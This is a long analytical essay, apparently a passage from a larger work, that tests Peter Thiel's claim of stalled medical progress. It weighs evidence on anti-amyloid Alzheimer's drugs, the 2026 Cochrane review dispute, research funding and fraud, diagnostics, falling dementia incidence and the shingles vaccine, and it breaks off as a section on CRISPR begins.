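Biogen, an American drug company, tested aducanumab in two trials of identical design with about 3,300 patients in total. It stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis had predicted failure. Once the remaining data came in, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 percent less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on the CDR-SB. In the other trial, patients on the high dose had declined very slightly more than those on placebo.

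Biogen applied for approval anyway. In November 2020 the FDA asked a panel of outside experts whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no and one was uncertain. The agency overruled them in June 2021 and granted accelerated approval because aducanumab cleared plaques. Three members of the panel resigned in protest.

The drug then failed commercially. Biogen first priced it at $56,000 a year. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, decided to cover it only for patients in approved studies, and European regulators refused to license it. Biogen withdrew aducanumab in 2024, before completing the follow-up trial that was supposed to confirm a benefit.

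This episode bears on Thiel's explanation of slow medical progress, which is now mainly that the FDA is too cautious. The agency took more risk than its advisers wanted, and patients gained almost nothing. Insurers and doctors also wanted convincing evidence, so relaxing the FDA's rule only shifted the dispute to them. A defender of Thiel could reply that the agency was right in principle. It gave lecanemab the same kind of approval in January 2023, and a large trial showed a benefit, though the benefit is known only because the trial was run.

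### Lecanemab and donanemab

In *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, van Dyck, Swanson and colleagues randomly assigned 1,795 people aged 50 to 90 to lecanemab or placebo in a double-blind trial. All had tested positive for amyloid and had mild dementia or the milder memory trouble that often precedes it. They received an intravenous drip every two weeks for 18 months. Their CDR-SB scores started at about 3.2 and rose by 1.21 points on lecanemab and 1.66 on placebo.

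Press coverage mostly reported this result as a 27 percent slowing of decline. The placebo group declined by 1.66 points, and 27 percent of that is 0.45 points. After 18 months the average patient on placebo stood at about 4.9 and the average patient on lecanemab at about 4.4. Critics sometimes divide 0.45 by the scale's 18 points and put the benefit at 2.5 percent of the scale, which understates it because nobody in early Alzheimer's crosses the whole scale in 18 months. The 27 percent figure makes the benefit seem larger than it was to anyone who doesn't know how little the placebo group declined.

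Eli Lilly tested donanemab in 1,736 people aged 60 to 85, at 277 centres in eight countries. They received a drip every four weeks for up to 72 weeks, and doctors measured the outcome at week 76. Patients whose plaques had cleared were switched to placebo without being told. The FDA approved donanemab in July 2024, a year after it gave lecanemab full approval.

Figures for lecanemab's side effects appear in *Anti-Amyloid Immunotherapies for Alzheimer’s Disease*, a clinical review. The table sets them beside those for donanemab.

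| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| People enrolled | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Worsening on the CDR-SB, drug v placebo | 1.21 v 1.66 points | 1.72 v 2.42 points |
| Difference | 0.45 points (27%) | 0.70 points (29%) |
| Brain swelling on scans, drug v placebo | 12.6% v 1.7% | 24.0% v 2.1% |
| Swelling with symptoms, drug v placebo | 2.8% v 0% | 6.1% v 0.1% |
| Brain bleeding on scans, drug v placebo | 17% v 8.7% | 31.4% v 13.6% |

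This table is not a fair comparison of the two drugs, because the donanemab trial enrolled sicker people who declined faster. The donanemab results can also be reported as anything from 22 to 36 percent slowing, depending on the patients and the scale. Lilly concentrated on the two-thirds of its patients who had low or medium levels of tau. Among them the difference on the CDR-SB was 0.67 points, slightly less than the 0.70 for everyone, but this was a 36 percent slowing instead of 29 because these patients declined more slowly on placebo. On Lilly's main scale, the slowing in the whole group was 22 percent.

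The risks vary between patients. Honig, Sabbagh and colleagues reported in *Updated safety results from phase 3 lecanemab study in early Alzheimer’s disease* that 34.5 percent of patients with two copies of ApoE4 had swelling. They attributed no deaths in the main trial to lecanemab, but nine people died during the extension, and the investigators thought the drug might have contributed to four of those deaths. In the donanemab trial, investigators linked three deaths to the drug and one to placebo.

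### What counts as a meaningful difference

A difference of half a point can be real and still too small for anyone to notice. Santos and da Silva put the smallest important change on the CDR-SB at about one point for people with mild memory trouble and two points for people with mild dementia. The effects of both drugs were smaller than either threshold.

The comparison is not quite fair to the drugs, because those thresholds describe a change in one person, while 0.45 and 0.70 are averages over hundreds of people. Some of them may have gained a lot and others nothing. In the donanemab trial, 34 percent of patients on placebo moved to a worse stage of the disease, compared with 23 percent on the drug. At that rate, doctors would have to treat about nine people for 18 months to keep one of them from getting worse by a stage. The drug would also cause swelling visible on a brain scan in about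 two of those nine, and about one in 17 people treated would have swelling with symptoms.

Physician's Weekly's *Lecanemab May Slow Decline of Cognition and Function in AD* expressed the effect as time, reporting that patients on lecanemab would take 25.5 months to reach the level that patients on placebo reached at 18 months, a delay of seven and a half months. But the blinded trial lasted only 18 months, so this figure assumes that each group would have kept declining at a constant rate.

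Side effects may also have exaggerated the benefit. A patient who develops swelling, or feels ill during the drip, can guess that it contained the drug, so the trial is no longer blind for that patient. When Lilly's researchers disregarded scores recorded after swelling or an infusion reaction, the result on their main scale hardly changed. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it may explain part of it.

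Lecanemab made a difference of 1.4 points on a longer version of the ADAS-Cog after 18 months, about half of what the older drug donepezil achieves on the original version in six. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the donepezil trials mostly enrolled people with more advanced dementia. The antibodies also add to the older drugs instead of replacing them, since about 60 percent of the patients in the donanemab trial were already taking one. Even so, a pill from 1996 does at least as much for memory in the short run as a fortnightly drip with regular brain scans, so the case for the antibodies depends on whether their benefit grows over time.

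### The Cochrane review and the argument over it

In April 2026 Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, published the most negative assessment so far. In *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia*, Nonino, Minozzi and colleagues (2026) combined 17 randomised trials of seven antibodies, with 20,342 participants. They called the effect on memory and dementia severity "trivial", and the effect on daily life small at best. Scans showed swelling in 119 of every 1,000 people on an antibody and 12 of every 1,000 on placebo.

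Francesco Nonino went further in Cochrane's press release, *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer's drugs show no clinically meaningful effect*, saying that the drugs "make no meaningful difference to patients". The review also concluded that removing amyloid does not seem to help and that researchers should try other approaches. Thiel had told Douthat something similar a year earlier, though he had added an insult.

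Other researchers objected at once, mainly to how the review grouped the drugs. Alzheimer's Society's *New Cochrane review of amyloid targeting Alzheimer’s disease treatments* pointed out that only two of the 17 trials were of lecanemab or donanemab. Of the other 15, 12 had failed and three were of aducanumab, which is no longer on sale. Tijms, van Harten and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical framing of Amyloid beta monoclonal antibody trials in Alzheimer's disease*, argued that an average may describe none of the drugs, because by the review's own figures about two-thirds of the variation between results on the CDR-SB reflected real differences rather than chance. Frederiksen, Boada and colleagues (2026), in *Class-level aggregation obscures clinically relevant heterogeneity in anti-amyloid antibody trials*, also objected to averaging across the whole class.

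Many of the review's critics have a stake in whether the drugs work. Snyder, Tampi and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Cochrane review has serious flaws*, asked Cochrane's editors to consider correcting its press materials. Their co-authors include John Hardy, who proposed the amyloid hypothesis, and Christopher van Dyck, who led the lecanemab trial. Several signatories of Van Weehaeghe, Varrone and colleagues' *Letter to the editor*, a critical letter from the European Association of Nuclear Medicine, declared payments from Lilly, Eisai or Biogen, which make or sell the drugs. The critics' arguments still deserve consideration, but these interests are a reason to check them. Drug companies also paid for all 17 trials in the review.

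Nonino and colleagues replied in October. According to *Competing values, conflicting views*, an editorial in the Cochrane Library (Lasserson and Sarkar, 2026), they argued that it is legitimate to pool the drugs' results because the drugs share a target, and that readers can look up each antibody's results in the review. They also argued that the effect on memory and thinking is below the threshold of clinical importance whether the drugs are analysed together or separately.

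The last reply is the one that matters most, and it is easy to check by grouping the trials in different ways.

| Trials included | Difference on the CDR-SB |
|---|---|
| All antibodies with usable data (nine trials) | About 0.3 points |
| High-dose aducanumab, gantenerumab, lecanemab and donanemab (six trials) | About 0.3 points |
| Lecanemab alone | 0.45 points |
| Donanemab alone | 0.70 points |

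The first figure is Santos and da Silva's conversion of the review's result. The second is a simple average of the six trials in which an antibody removed a lot of plaque. It ignores differences in the trials' size and length, so it is only a rough guide. But this way of choosing trials doesn't depend on whether patients benefited, whereas counting only approved drugs guarantees a good result by leaving out the failures. Tijms and colleagues complain that the review omitted the main results for gantenerumab, but including them would not have made the antibodies look better.

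Every row is therefore below one point, so better grouping does not turn a small effect into a large one. The critics are right, though, that a patient deciding about donanemab should look at the donanemab trial and ignore the average.

The review's claim that removing amyloid doesn't help, however, is much weaker than the critics' case against it. Santos and da Silva argue that an average that includes drugs that never cleared plaque can't show what happens when plaque is cleared. They cite a newer analysis of whether patients did better when a drug removed more amyloid, which estimated a gain of about 0.06 points on the CDR-SB for every 10 centiloids removed. By that estimate, lecanemab should produce a gain of about 0.35 points and donanemab about 0.5, somewhat less than their trials found. The calculation assumes that the drugs help only by removing amyloid. If it is roughly right, removing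 amyloid does help, but clearing all of a typical patient's 100 centiloids would gain only about 0.6 points over the length of a trial.

Regulators have also disagreed about the same trials. The European Medicines Agency first rejected both drugs, then authorised them for people with no more than one copy of ApoE4. In 2025 the body that advises England's health service recommended against routine use of either drug. It reopened the question in March 2026 after appeals, and by September it had not issued final guidance.

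### New results in late 2026

The most interesting recent drug, diranersen, targets tau rather than amyloid. It is a short strand of synthetic genetic material that attaches to the cell's instructions for making tau, so the cell makes less of it. Doctors inject it into the fluid around the spinal cord. Biogen (2026) tested three dosing schedules against placebo in CELIA, a phase 2 trial with 416 participants. Tau in the spinal fluid fell by 50 to 65 percent.

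After 76 weeks, the 60 patients on the lowest dose had declined 0.54 points less on the CDR-SB than the placebo group, a 26 percent smaller decline. The differences from placebo were smaller on the two higher dosing schedules, at 0.28 and 0.18 points. Biogen had designed the trial, CELIA, to show that more drug would bring more benefit, so it missed its main goal. Diranersen made no difference at 76 weeks on a separate scale of daily functioning. Bell (2026), in *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer’s drugs*, noted that nobody could say why the higher doses did no better.

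In November Biogen reported that the gap in the lowest-dose group had widened to 1.09 points by week 96, or 38 percent less decline. If that held up, it would be the first drug to pass the one-point mark. However, *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) quotes the neurologist Hanul Bhandari, who points out that the later data come from an extension in which patients knew they were getting the drug. The placebo group had by then received one dose or none. The figure also comes from the best of three small groups, which usually makes a drug look better than it is. Biogen plans to start a phase 3 trial in 2027.

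Another drug, AR1001, did worse. It is a daily pill from the South Korean company AriBio, meant to increase blood flow to the brain. In a phase 3 trial with 1,535 patients, those on the drug did slightly better after a year, but the difference could have been due to chance. pharmaphorum's *Mixed results for experimental Alzheimer's therapies at CTAD* (2026) reports that AriBio drew attention to the patients taking no other Alzheimer's drug, whose decline was 31 percent slower. A subgroup result like this can be a reason to run a new trial, but it doesn't make the original trial a success, because a company that looks at enough subgroups will nearly always find one that did well.

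EconoTimes' *Eisai and Biogen Report Five-Year Leqembi Results Against External Cohorts* (2026) gives a difference of 2.05 points on the CDR-SB for lecanemab at five years, up from 1.00 at three years. The placebo group ended at 18 months, so the companies compared their patients with people in a separate long-term study of Alzheimer's, which makes the result less impressive than it would be from a randomised comparison. Only 351 patients stayed on lecanemab for five years, and those who were declining fastest or had side effects were probably more likely to leave.

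Better evidence that the benefit lasts comes from patients who started late. At the end of the lecanemab trial, patients on placebo could switch to the drug, which the others had been randomly assigned to start 18 months earlier. If lecanemab only masked symptoms, the late starters should have caught up. Santos and da Silva report that they had not caught up by 36 months, and that the early starters were worsening about 30 percent more slowly. In the donanemab extension, which kept patients and doctors blinded, the figure was similar, at 27 percent. These were exploratory analyses by the companies, and many patients had not yet been followed for the full three years, but they are the best sign so far that the antibodies alter the course of the disease.

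If amyloid does its damage early, the drugs should work best in people who have no symptoms yet. Lilly is testing donanemab in such people. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)*, the trial has about 3,000 participants aged 55 to 80 who have normal memory but signs of amyloid in their blood, and it will follow them for up to 332 weeks. A similar trial of lecanemab, AHEAD 3-45, is also under way, and neither had reported results as of September 2026. An earlier prevention trial failed, but it used solanezumab, which doesn't remove plaques. A clear failure this time would be much stronger evidence against the amyloid hypothesis than the Cochrane review was.

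### No treatment, no cure and no progress

Alzheimer's has had a treatment since 1993. Donepezil and similar drugs have small effects, but they have repeatedly outperformed placebo in trials, and they are cheap.

No drug cures, stops or reverses Alzheimer's disease, and the average patient in every one of these trials kept getting worse. Rowe, who defends the antibodies, told Hoffman that "they just buy you a bit of time". If Thiel meant only that there is no cure, he was right, and few researchers would disagree.

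The claim of "zero progress" is false, because by June 2025 two large trials had shown that drugs could slow the decline, which no drug could do in 1985. The delay seems to last for at least three years. But progress has still been disappointing. After four decades of work and trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, the drugs make a difference of about half a point on an 18-point scale, at some risk to the patient. It is reasonable to call that slow, whether or not the field is the "racket" that Thiel described.

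Medicine produced no effective drug for Alzheimer's between 1935 and 1975, and several weak ones between 1985 and 2025. Treatment therefore advanced more in the later period. The example Thiel cites most often in medicine shows that the disease is very hard to treat, but it doesn't show that progress slowed, which the careful version of his thesis would need.

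## Alzheimer's research funding, diagnosis and dementia rates

Thiel's complaint to Douthat that researchers were "completely stuck on beta amyloids" is about where money and jobs went. Grant records can help test it, and health records can help show whether anything besides drugs has improved. Drug trials can't answer either question, but the records are easier to misread than a trial because neither the grants nor the patients were assigned at random.

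Engadget published its rebuttal on the day the interview appeared. Its main source was Sterling Johnson, whose team runs one of the largest and longest studies of people at risk of Alzheimer's. Johnson called the older drugs "window dressing", but he thought the last 20 years had been "actually pretty extraordinary" because researchers can now detect the disease about two decades before symptoms. In response to the claim that research was stuck, Engadget quoted the Alzheimer's Association, a large American charity that had answered a similar complaint from Robert F. Kennedy Jr. the month before.

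The Engadget article makes a harmless error in calling Kennedy the head of the FDA. He is Secretary of Health and Human Services, the department that includes the FDA. A more serious problem is its claim that the antibody gantenerumab nearly halved the number of people who developed symptoms in "an early test of 73 participants" with inherited mutations. Those 73 people were in the extension of a trial that had already missed its goal. The reduction applied only to the 22 who had no symptoms at the start and had taken the drug longest, about eight years on average. The extension had no placebo group, and the difference could have been due to chance. The article also left out that gantenerumab had since failed in two much larger trials.

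### How much of the research was about amyloid

Kennedy told Congress in May 2025 that for 20 years the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, had directed Alzheimer's research to one hypothesis and shut down the others. The Alzheimer's Association replied in *Contrary to Clear, Verifiable Facts, Secretary Kennedy Continues to Repeat Harmful Myths* that less than 14 percent of the new Alzheimer's projects the NIH funded between 2014 and 2023 focused on amyloid as a target for treatment. It added that in September 2024 the National Institute on Aging, the part of the NIH responsible for most of this work, was funding 495 trials.

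The figure of 495 is nearly irrelevant because it includes trials that test no drug. The Alzheimer's Association's *Harmful Myths about Alzheimer's Research Must Stop* gives a more useful count: the institute had 68 active drug trials that month, and 14 of them, about a fifth, tested amyloid drugs.

In *Blots on a Field?*, an investigation for the journal *Science*, the journalist Charles Piller (2022) gave a much higher share. He wrote that the NIH was spending about $1.6 billion that year on projects that mention amyloid, roughly half its Alzheimer's budget. Both shares can be correct. Piller's half includes projects that merely measure amyloid while testing something else, so it overstates commitment to the theory. The charity's 14 percent understates it, because it leaves out laboratory work on how amyloid does its damage. The charity also counted projects, which vary a great deal in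 cost, rather than money.

Neither number covers the period that Thiel and Kennedy were mostly complaining about. The best figures for that period are in *Why there's no cure for Alzheimer's* (Beckstrom, 2019), an American Public Media investigation of drugs in trials.

| Period | What was counted | Share on amyloid | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2012 | Alzheimer's drug studies | Over two-thirds | Beckstrom |
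| 2015–2018 | Drugs in major studies each year | Over half | Beckstrom |
| 2014–2023 | New NIH projects with amyloid as the treatment target | Under 14% | Alzheimer's Association |
| 2022 | NIH spending on projects that mention amyloid | About half | Piller |
| September 2024 | Active drug trials at the National Institute on Aging | 14 of 68 (21%) | Alzheimer's Association |

The rows count different things, so they don't form a single trend. The first two are mostly about companies, which pay for the great majority of drug trials, while the charity's figures, including the 14 percent, are about the government. The 14 percent therefore doesn't show that the drug industry kept an open mind, and the industry plainly didn't keep one until at least the late 2010s.

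Increased funding partly explains why Alzheimer's research later broadened. According to the Alzheimer's Association's *Milestones 2026* (2026), the NIH spent $445 million on Alzheimer's in 2011 and $2.4 billion on Alzheimer's and other dementias in 2019, and the total has since approached $4 billion. That budget allowed the NIH to keep funding amyloid research while also funding a lot of other work. Thiel's "completely stuck" complaint would have been largely fair in 2010, but it was out of date by 2025.

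### Rejected papers and grants

In June 2019 the science journalist Sharon Begley published an investigation on the medical news site STAT, based on interviews with more than two dozen scientists who worked outside the amyloid theory. Several of them called the people who controlled the field a "cabal".

In 1991, Ruth Itzhaki of the University of Manchester found the cold sore virus in the brains of people who had died with Alzheimer's. Nearly half a dozen journals rejected her paper. In 2004 she applied for an Alzheimer's Association fellowship for unconventional work. One reviewer gave her top marks, but another called the role of infections "a fringe topic", and she did not get the fellowship. The Association, which now defends the field's open-mindedness, was therefore one of the funders that Begley's sources complained about. Rachael Neve, who helped to discover an important Alzheimer's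 gene, said that an NIH official told her to collaborate with amyloid researchers or lose her grants.

Such stories are hard to weigh because Begley sought out dissenters and most NIH applications fail, whatever their subject. Proving bias would require knowing how often equally good amyloid proposals failed. Nikolaos Robakis of Mount Sinai told Begley that his doubts had cost him grants, yet the NIH had funded him continuously.

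Admissions from supporters of amyloid research are more persuasive. Zaven Khachaturian, who used to run Alzheimer's research at the National Institute on Aging, had promoted the amyloid discoveries to Congress to win funding. He told Beckstrom that the amyloid theory had turned into an "infallible belief system". Dennis Selkoe of Harvard, one of the theory's main proponents, told Begley he was sure that broader research would have put the field further ahead, though he blamed small budgets and denied that anyone had set out to suppress rivals.

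"Racket" is still the wrong word, because a racket makes money for the people who run it and drug companies lost billions of dollars on amyloid. A scientist from the industry gave Begley a more ordinary explanation for why they persisted. An executive whose amyloid drug failed could say that the leading academics had recommended it, an excuse that would not have been available to one who had backed another idea and failed.

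It is also unclear whether a more open field would have found a good drug by now. *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*, a 2026 review, concludes that drugs aimed at other targets have failed as well. Researchers at Columbia University eventually tested Itzhaki's idea by giving 120 people with early Alzheimer's either an antiviral drug or a placebo. By 2025, they had found that patients on the drug declined more over 78 weeks than those on placebo. The treatment may have come too late in the disease to help, which defenders of the early amyloid antibodies also say about those drugs.

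### Manipulated images

Some of the evidence for amyloid was probably fraudulent. In a 2006 Nature paper, Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues at the University of Minnesota reported that they had extracted a particular form of amyloid from genetically engineered mice, and that rats injected with it seemed to lose their memory. Years later the neuroscientist Matthew Schrag noticed that someone appeared to have altered the paper's images, including the ones meant to prove that this form of amyloid was present. Piller published Schrag's findings in 2022, and Nature retracted the paper in 2024.

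Piller told Waters in the interview *Photoshopped Images, Scientific Fraud Derail Quest for Alzheimer's Treatments* that the paper had been the fourth most cited article on laboratory research into Alzheimer's since it came out. He then searched PubPeer, a website where scientists flag problems in published work, and identified 46 Alzheimer's researchers with suspect images in many hundreds of papers. The most powerful was Eliezer Masliah, who ran the neuroscience division of the National Institute on Aging from 2016. Schrag and other image analysts questioned 132 of Masliah's roughly 800 papers. The NIH found misconduct in two and announced in 2024 that he no longer held the job.

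The figure of 46 researchers doesn't measure how common fraud is, because Piller started from people whom others had already flagged, in a field of thousands. He acknowledges that the publishing process can leave marks that look like tampering, and he thinks the vast majority of Alzheimer's researchers are honest.

The Alzheimer's Association maintains that the fraudulent studies were "not pivotal". This is true of the amyloid theory itself, which rests on genetic discoveries from around 1990. Companies had tested an amyloid vaccine on patients by 2002, four years before the Nature paper, and neither lecanemab nor donanemab was developed from that paper. The charity is less convincing when it says that later research did not depend on these studies. Other laboratories failed to reproduce the 2006 result, but scientists kept citing it for 16 years, and it probably led to some grants.

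The Mercatus Center's *Potentially Tainted Alzheimer's Research Exposes Flaws in NIH Funding Process* reports that when Lesné received a major NIH grant in May 2022, the official in charge of it was a co-author of the 2006 paper. The article doesn't allege that the official did anything improper, but the situation is close to what Thiel described as people "reinforcing themselves".

### Brain scans and blood tests

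In 1985 a doctor could diagnose Alzheimer's only from symptoms, and only an autopsy could confirm it. Researchers first scanned a living patient for amyloid in 2002. In these scans, patients receive an injection of a slightly radioactive substance that sticks to amyloid plaques, and the scanner shows where it collects. The FDA approved the first such substance in 2012 and one for tau tangles in 2020. When researchers compared amyloid scans with autopsies done within two years, the scans had detected plaques in 92 percent of the people who had them, with no false positives.

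The scans also showed that doctors had often misdiagnosed patients. According to Beckstrom, between a quarter and a third of people with dementia had no plaques. Eli Lilly therefore scanned everyone before its 2013 trial of solanezumab to make sure that they had amyloid for the drug to act on. The drug still failed, but this time the inclusion of patients without amyloid could not explain the failure.

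Blood tests are newer and much cheaper. As plaques build up, nerve cells release more of an altered form of tau called p-tau217, a little of which reaches the blood. The stickiest form of amyloid becomes scarcer there, apparently because more of it stays in the brain. In May 2025 the FDA cleared a test that measures the ratio of the two, for people aged 55 and over with symptoms. In a study of 499 such people, 91.7 percent of those who tested positive had amyloid on a scan or in their spinal fluid, and 97.3 percent of those who tested negative did not. Fewer than one in five got an unclear result.

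In a 2024 Swedish study of patients with memory problems, a blood test for Alzheimer's was right about 91 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for specialists and 61 percent for primary care doctors.

The reliability of a positive result depends on who takes the test, though. A test might be right for 90 percent of people with amyloid and 90 percent of people without it. Among 1,000 patients at a memory clinic, half of whom have amyloid, it would give 450 correct positives and 50 false ones, so 90 percent of positives would be correct. Among 1,000 healthy people in late middle age, of whom perhaps 150 have amyloid, it would give 135 correct positives and 85 false ones, so nearly four in ten positives would be wrong.

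Roughly a third of older people with normal memory have plaques, and most of them never develop dementia, so even a correct positive test does not mean that a person will develop it. The National Academies' *Preventing and Treating Dementia* (2025) says that doctors still lack validated and accessible tools for detecting early disease in diverse populations.

Johnson's claim about diagnosis is therefore sound, and it is the best part of the Engadget article. But patients gain less from an early diagnosis of Alzheimer's than from one of breast cancer, because Alzheimer's treatments do so little. For now, the tests mostly help doctors rule out Alzheimer's, choose patients for antibody treatment and run prevention trials. If one of those trials succeeds, the tests will look far more important.

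### Fewer cases at each age, more cases in total

Thiel's sentence was about dementia as well as Alzheimer's, and the risk of dementia at a given age has fallen substantially in rich countries.

The Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town and their descendants since 1948, has some of the best data on dementia rates. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, about 3.6 of every 100 participants aged 60 or over developed dementia within five years, after adjustment for age and sex. By around 2010 the figure was 2.0, a fall of 44 percent. A pooled analysis of seven studies in Europe and the United States, with about 49,000 people, found that the rate of new dementia cases had fallen by 13 percent per decade since 1988. Among older Americans on traditional Medicare, the share newly diagnosed with dementia each year fell from 3.5 percent in 2015 to 2.8 percent in 2021,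 after adjustment for age.

The trend isn't universal. One large survey in England found that incidence fell between 2002 and 2008 and then rose until 2016. Insurance records such as Medicare's also depend on how readily doctors diagnose dementia, so studies like Framingham, which examine all participants in much the same way for decades, are better evidence.

Alzheimer's research explains little of the decline in dementia rates. The likely causes are longer schooling, less smoking and better treatment of high blood pressure and heart disease, which damage the brain's blood vessels. In the Framingham study, the risk of dementia fell only among people who had finished high school. Only some of these causes are medical progress, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects from those of the others. Most of these studies did not use scans for diagnosis, so it is hard to tell how much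 of the decline was in Alzheimer's itself.

The number of people with dementia keeps growing. *Recombinant zoster vaccine is associated with a reduced risk of dementia* cites estimates of 57.4 million people worldwide in 2019 and 152.8 million by 2050. The number is rising because there are more old people. For example, if a country has one million people over 80 and 5 percent of them develop dementia each year, it has 50,000 new cases a year. If a generation later the risk has fallen to 3 percent but the country has two million people over 80, it has 60,000. If patients also live longer after diagnosis, the number living with dementia grows even faster. Among the Medicare patients, the share living with dementia rose from 10.5 to 11.8 percent even as new diagnoses became rarer.

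The risk of dementia at a given age is a better measure of medical progress than the total number of cases. The total can rise because more people survive to 85, which nobody would count as a failure, so someone who looks only at the total could easily conclude that medicine is doing worse than it is.

### The shingles vaccine

Some surprising evidence about preventing dementia comes from the shingles vaccine. Shingles is a painful rash that occurs when the chickenpox virus, which stays in the nerves for life, becomes active again. Several studies have found less dementia among people vaccinated against shingles. But vaccinated people tend to be more careful about their health, so they might have had less dementia even without the vaccine.

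This bias can be large. In *Recombinant zoster vaccine is associated with a reduced risk of dementia*, people who had the newer shingles vaccine had a 51 percent lower risk of dementia than unvaccinated people, but only a 27 percent lower risk than people who had a different vaccine. Limiting the comparison to vaccinated people removed almost half of the apparent benefit.

The shingles vaccination programme in Wales accidentally created a better test. When it began on 1 September 2013, people born on or after 2 September 1933 could get the older vaccine, Zostavax, and people born earlier never could. *A natural experiment on the effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia* (Eyting, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared people born just before and just after that date. Only 0.01 percent of those a week too old ever received the vaccine, compared with 47.2 percent of those a week younger.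 The two groups should otherwise be alike, as in a randomised trial, because a week's difference in age is unrelated to how careful people are.

Over the next seven years, eligible people were 1.3 percentage points less likely to develop dementia. Only 47.2 percent of them took up the offer, so the effect of the vaccine itself must be larger. Dividing 1.3 by 0.472 gives about 2.8 points. Eyting and colleagues, using a narrower range of birth dates, estimate 3.5 points, a relative reduction of 20 percent. At that rate, vaccinating about 29 people would prevent or delay one diagnosis, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 7.1 points.

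Eyting and colleagues looked for other explanations, but found no similar jump at 2 September in other years and no apparent effect of the vaccine on other common illnesses. The vaccine reduced shingles by about as much as it had in randomised trials, which suggests that the method works. The effect on dementia was stronger in women, and nobody has established why.

The same research group has since used age limits in other countries. *Effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia occurrence* covers Australia, where people who turned 80 just before November 2016 missed out on a free vaccine. Dementia was 1.8 percentage points less common among eligible people over about seven years. *Herpes zoster vaccination and incident dementia in Canada* (Pomirchy, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a difference of 2.0 points in Ontario over five and a half years. That estimate seems too large, because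 the Canadians were about 71, nine years younger than the Welsh, and dementia is much rarer at that age. The true effect is probably nearer the bottom of the plausible range of 0.4 to 3.5 points. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the same result in three countries.

*The effect of shingles vaccination at different stages of the dementia disease* (Xie, Eyting and colleagues, 2025) also reported fewer diagnoses of mild memory trouble after vaccination, and fewer deaths from dementia among people who already had it. It is unclear how the vaccine might do this. It may stop the virus from inflaming the brain, or it may strengthen the ageing immune system more generally.

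These results are awkward for both sides. If the vaccine really prevents a fifth of dementia cases over seven years, Thiel's claim of "zero progress" is too strong, because a product that reached the market in 2006 reduces dementia, possibly by more than any drug designed for Alzheimer's. But the results also suggest that viruses deserved more attention than they got when a reviewer dismissed Itzhaki's proposal, although she was studying a different herpesvirus. *Association Between Herpes Zoster Vaccination and Dementia Risk*, a 2026 review of 13 studies, concludes that causation has not yet been established. A randomised trial could establish it, but researchers would have to follow thousands of older people for years and withhold from some of them a vaccine already known to prevent shingles.

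## CRISPR gene editing as a counterexample

CRISPR gives Thiel's critics a much better case than Alzheimer's does. When he published his essay in 2011, nobody could change a chosen stretch of human DNA cheaply and easily. Twelve years later, doctors could prescribe a CRISPR treatment. In its main trial, nearly all the patients followed for long enough went a year without the attacks of pain that used to put them in hospital. But by late 2026 only about 200 people had received the treatment outside trials, so the strength of the example depends on whether one counts new abilities or patients treated.

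### How CRISPR finds, cuts and changes DNA

DNA is a double strand of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T, in which A pairs with T and C with G. The human genome has about three billion of these pairs. The usual form of CRISPR combines Cas9, a bacterial enzyme that cuts DNA, with a guide made of RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA. Researchers choose about 20 letters of the guide to match the place they want to cut.

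Inside a cell, Cas9 binds briefly wherever it meets a short signal in the DNA, normally two Gs in a row. There it pulls the strands apart, and the guide pairs with the exposed letters if they match. If the match is good enough, Cas9 cuts both strands. There are about a trillion possible sequences of 20 letters, so a well-chosen one should occur only once in the genome. But Cas9 can cut despite a few mismatches, so it sometimes cuts in the wrong place.

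The cell then repairs the break, and the repair produces the edit. Usually the cell joins the loose ends. If it does this perfectly, Cas9 can cut the same place again, until a repair adds or drops a few letters. Cells read the working part of a gene in groups of three letters, so losing one or two garbles everything after that point and usually disables the gene. To write in a particular sequence, researchers can supply a template for the cell to copy, but this works in fewer cells, and badly in cells that have stopped dividing. CRISPR is therefore much better at breaking genes than at correcting them.

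Base editing, which David Liu's laboratory at Harvard introduced in 2016, avoids cutting both strands of the DNA. It uses a version of Cas9 that nicks one strand and carries a second enzyme, which chemically turns a C into a T or an A into a G. Avoiding the double cut lowers the risk of losing a large piece of DNA or joining the wrong pieces together. However, standard base editors can make only four of the twelve possible single-letter changes, and they sometimes alter a neighbouring letter too.

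### From bacterial immunity to the Nobel Prize

In 1987 Japanese researchers found a strange run of repeated DNA in a gut bacterium. The Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica later noticed that some of the DNA between such repeats matched viruses that infect bacteria, and in 2005 he suggested that it was part of an immune system. Scientists at Danisco, a Danish food company, confirmed this in 2007 in a bacterium used to make yogurt. Bacteria that survived a viral attack had stored bits of the virus's DNA between their repeats, which made them resistant. Bacteria make RNA from these stored bits, and the RNA guides enzymes such as Cas9 to the virus when it returns.

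In a June 2012 paper in *Science*, Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues turned this defence into a tool. They merged two natural RNAs into a single guide and showed that changing the guide would direct Cas9 to a different DNA sequence. They worked only with DNA in test tubes, but by January 2013 other laboratories had edited human cells. Charpentier and Doudna won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2020.

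Researchers could already cut DNA at a chosen site before 2012, using proteins called zinc-finger nucleases, so it is a slight exaggeration to say that this power over DNA did not exist. Doctors began giving HIV patients cells edited with these proteins in 2009. But every new target needed a new protein, which took months and specialist skill to make. With CRISPR, a laboratory only has to order a new piece of RNA.

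Several journals rejected Mojica's paper before a minor one published it, which fits Thiel's complaint that peer review shuts out unusual ideas. But public money paid for much of the basic research, and scientists did it in the decades when, by his account, bureaucracy was stifling science.

### The sickle cell trial

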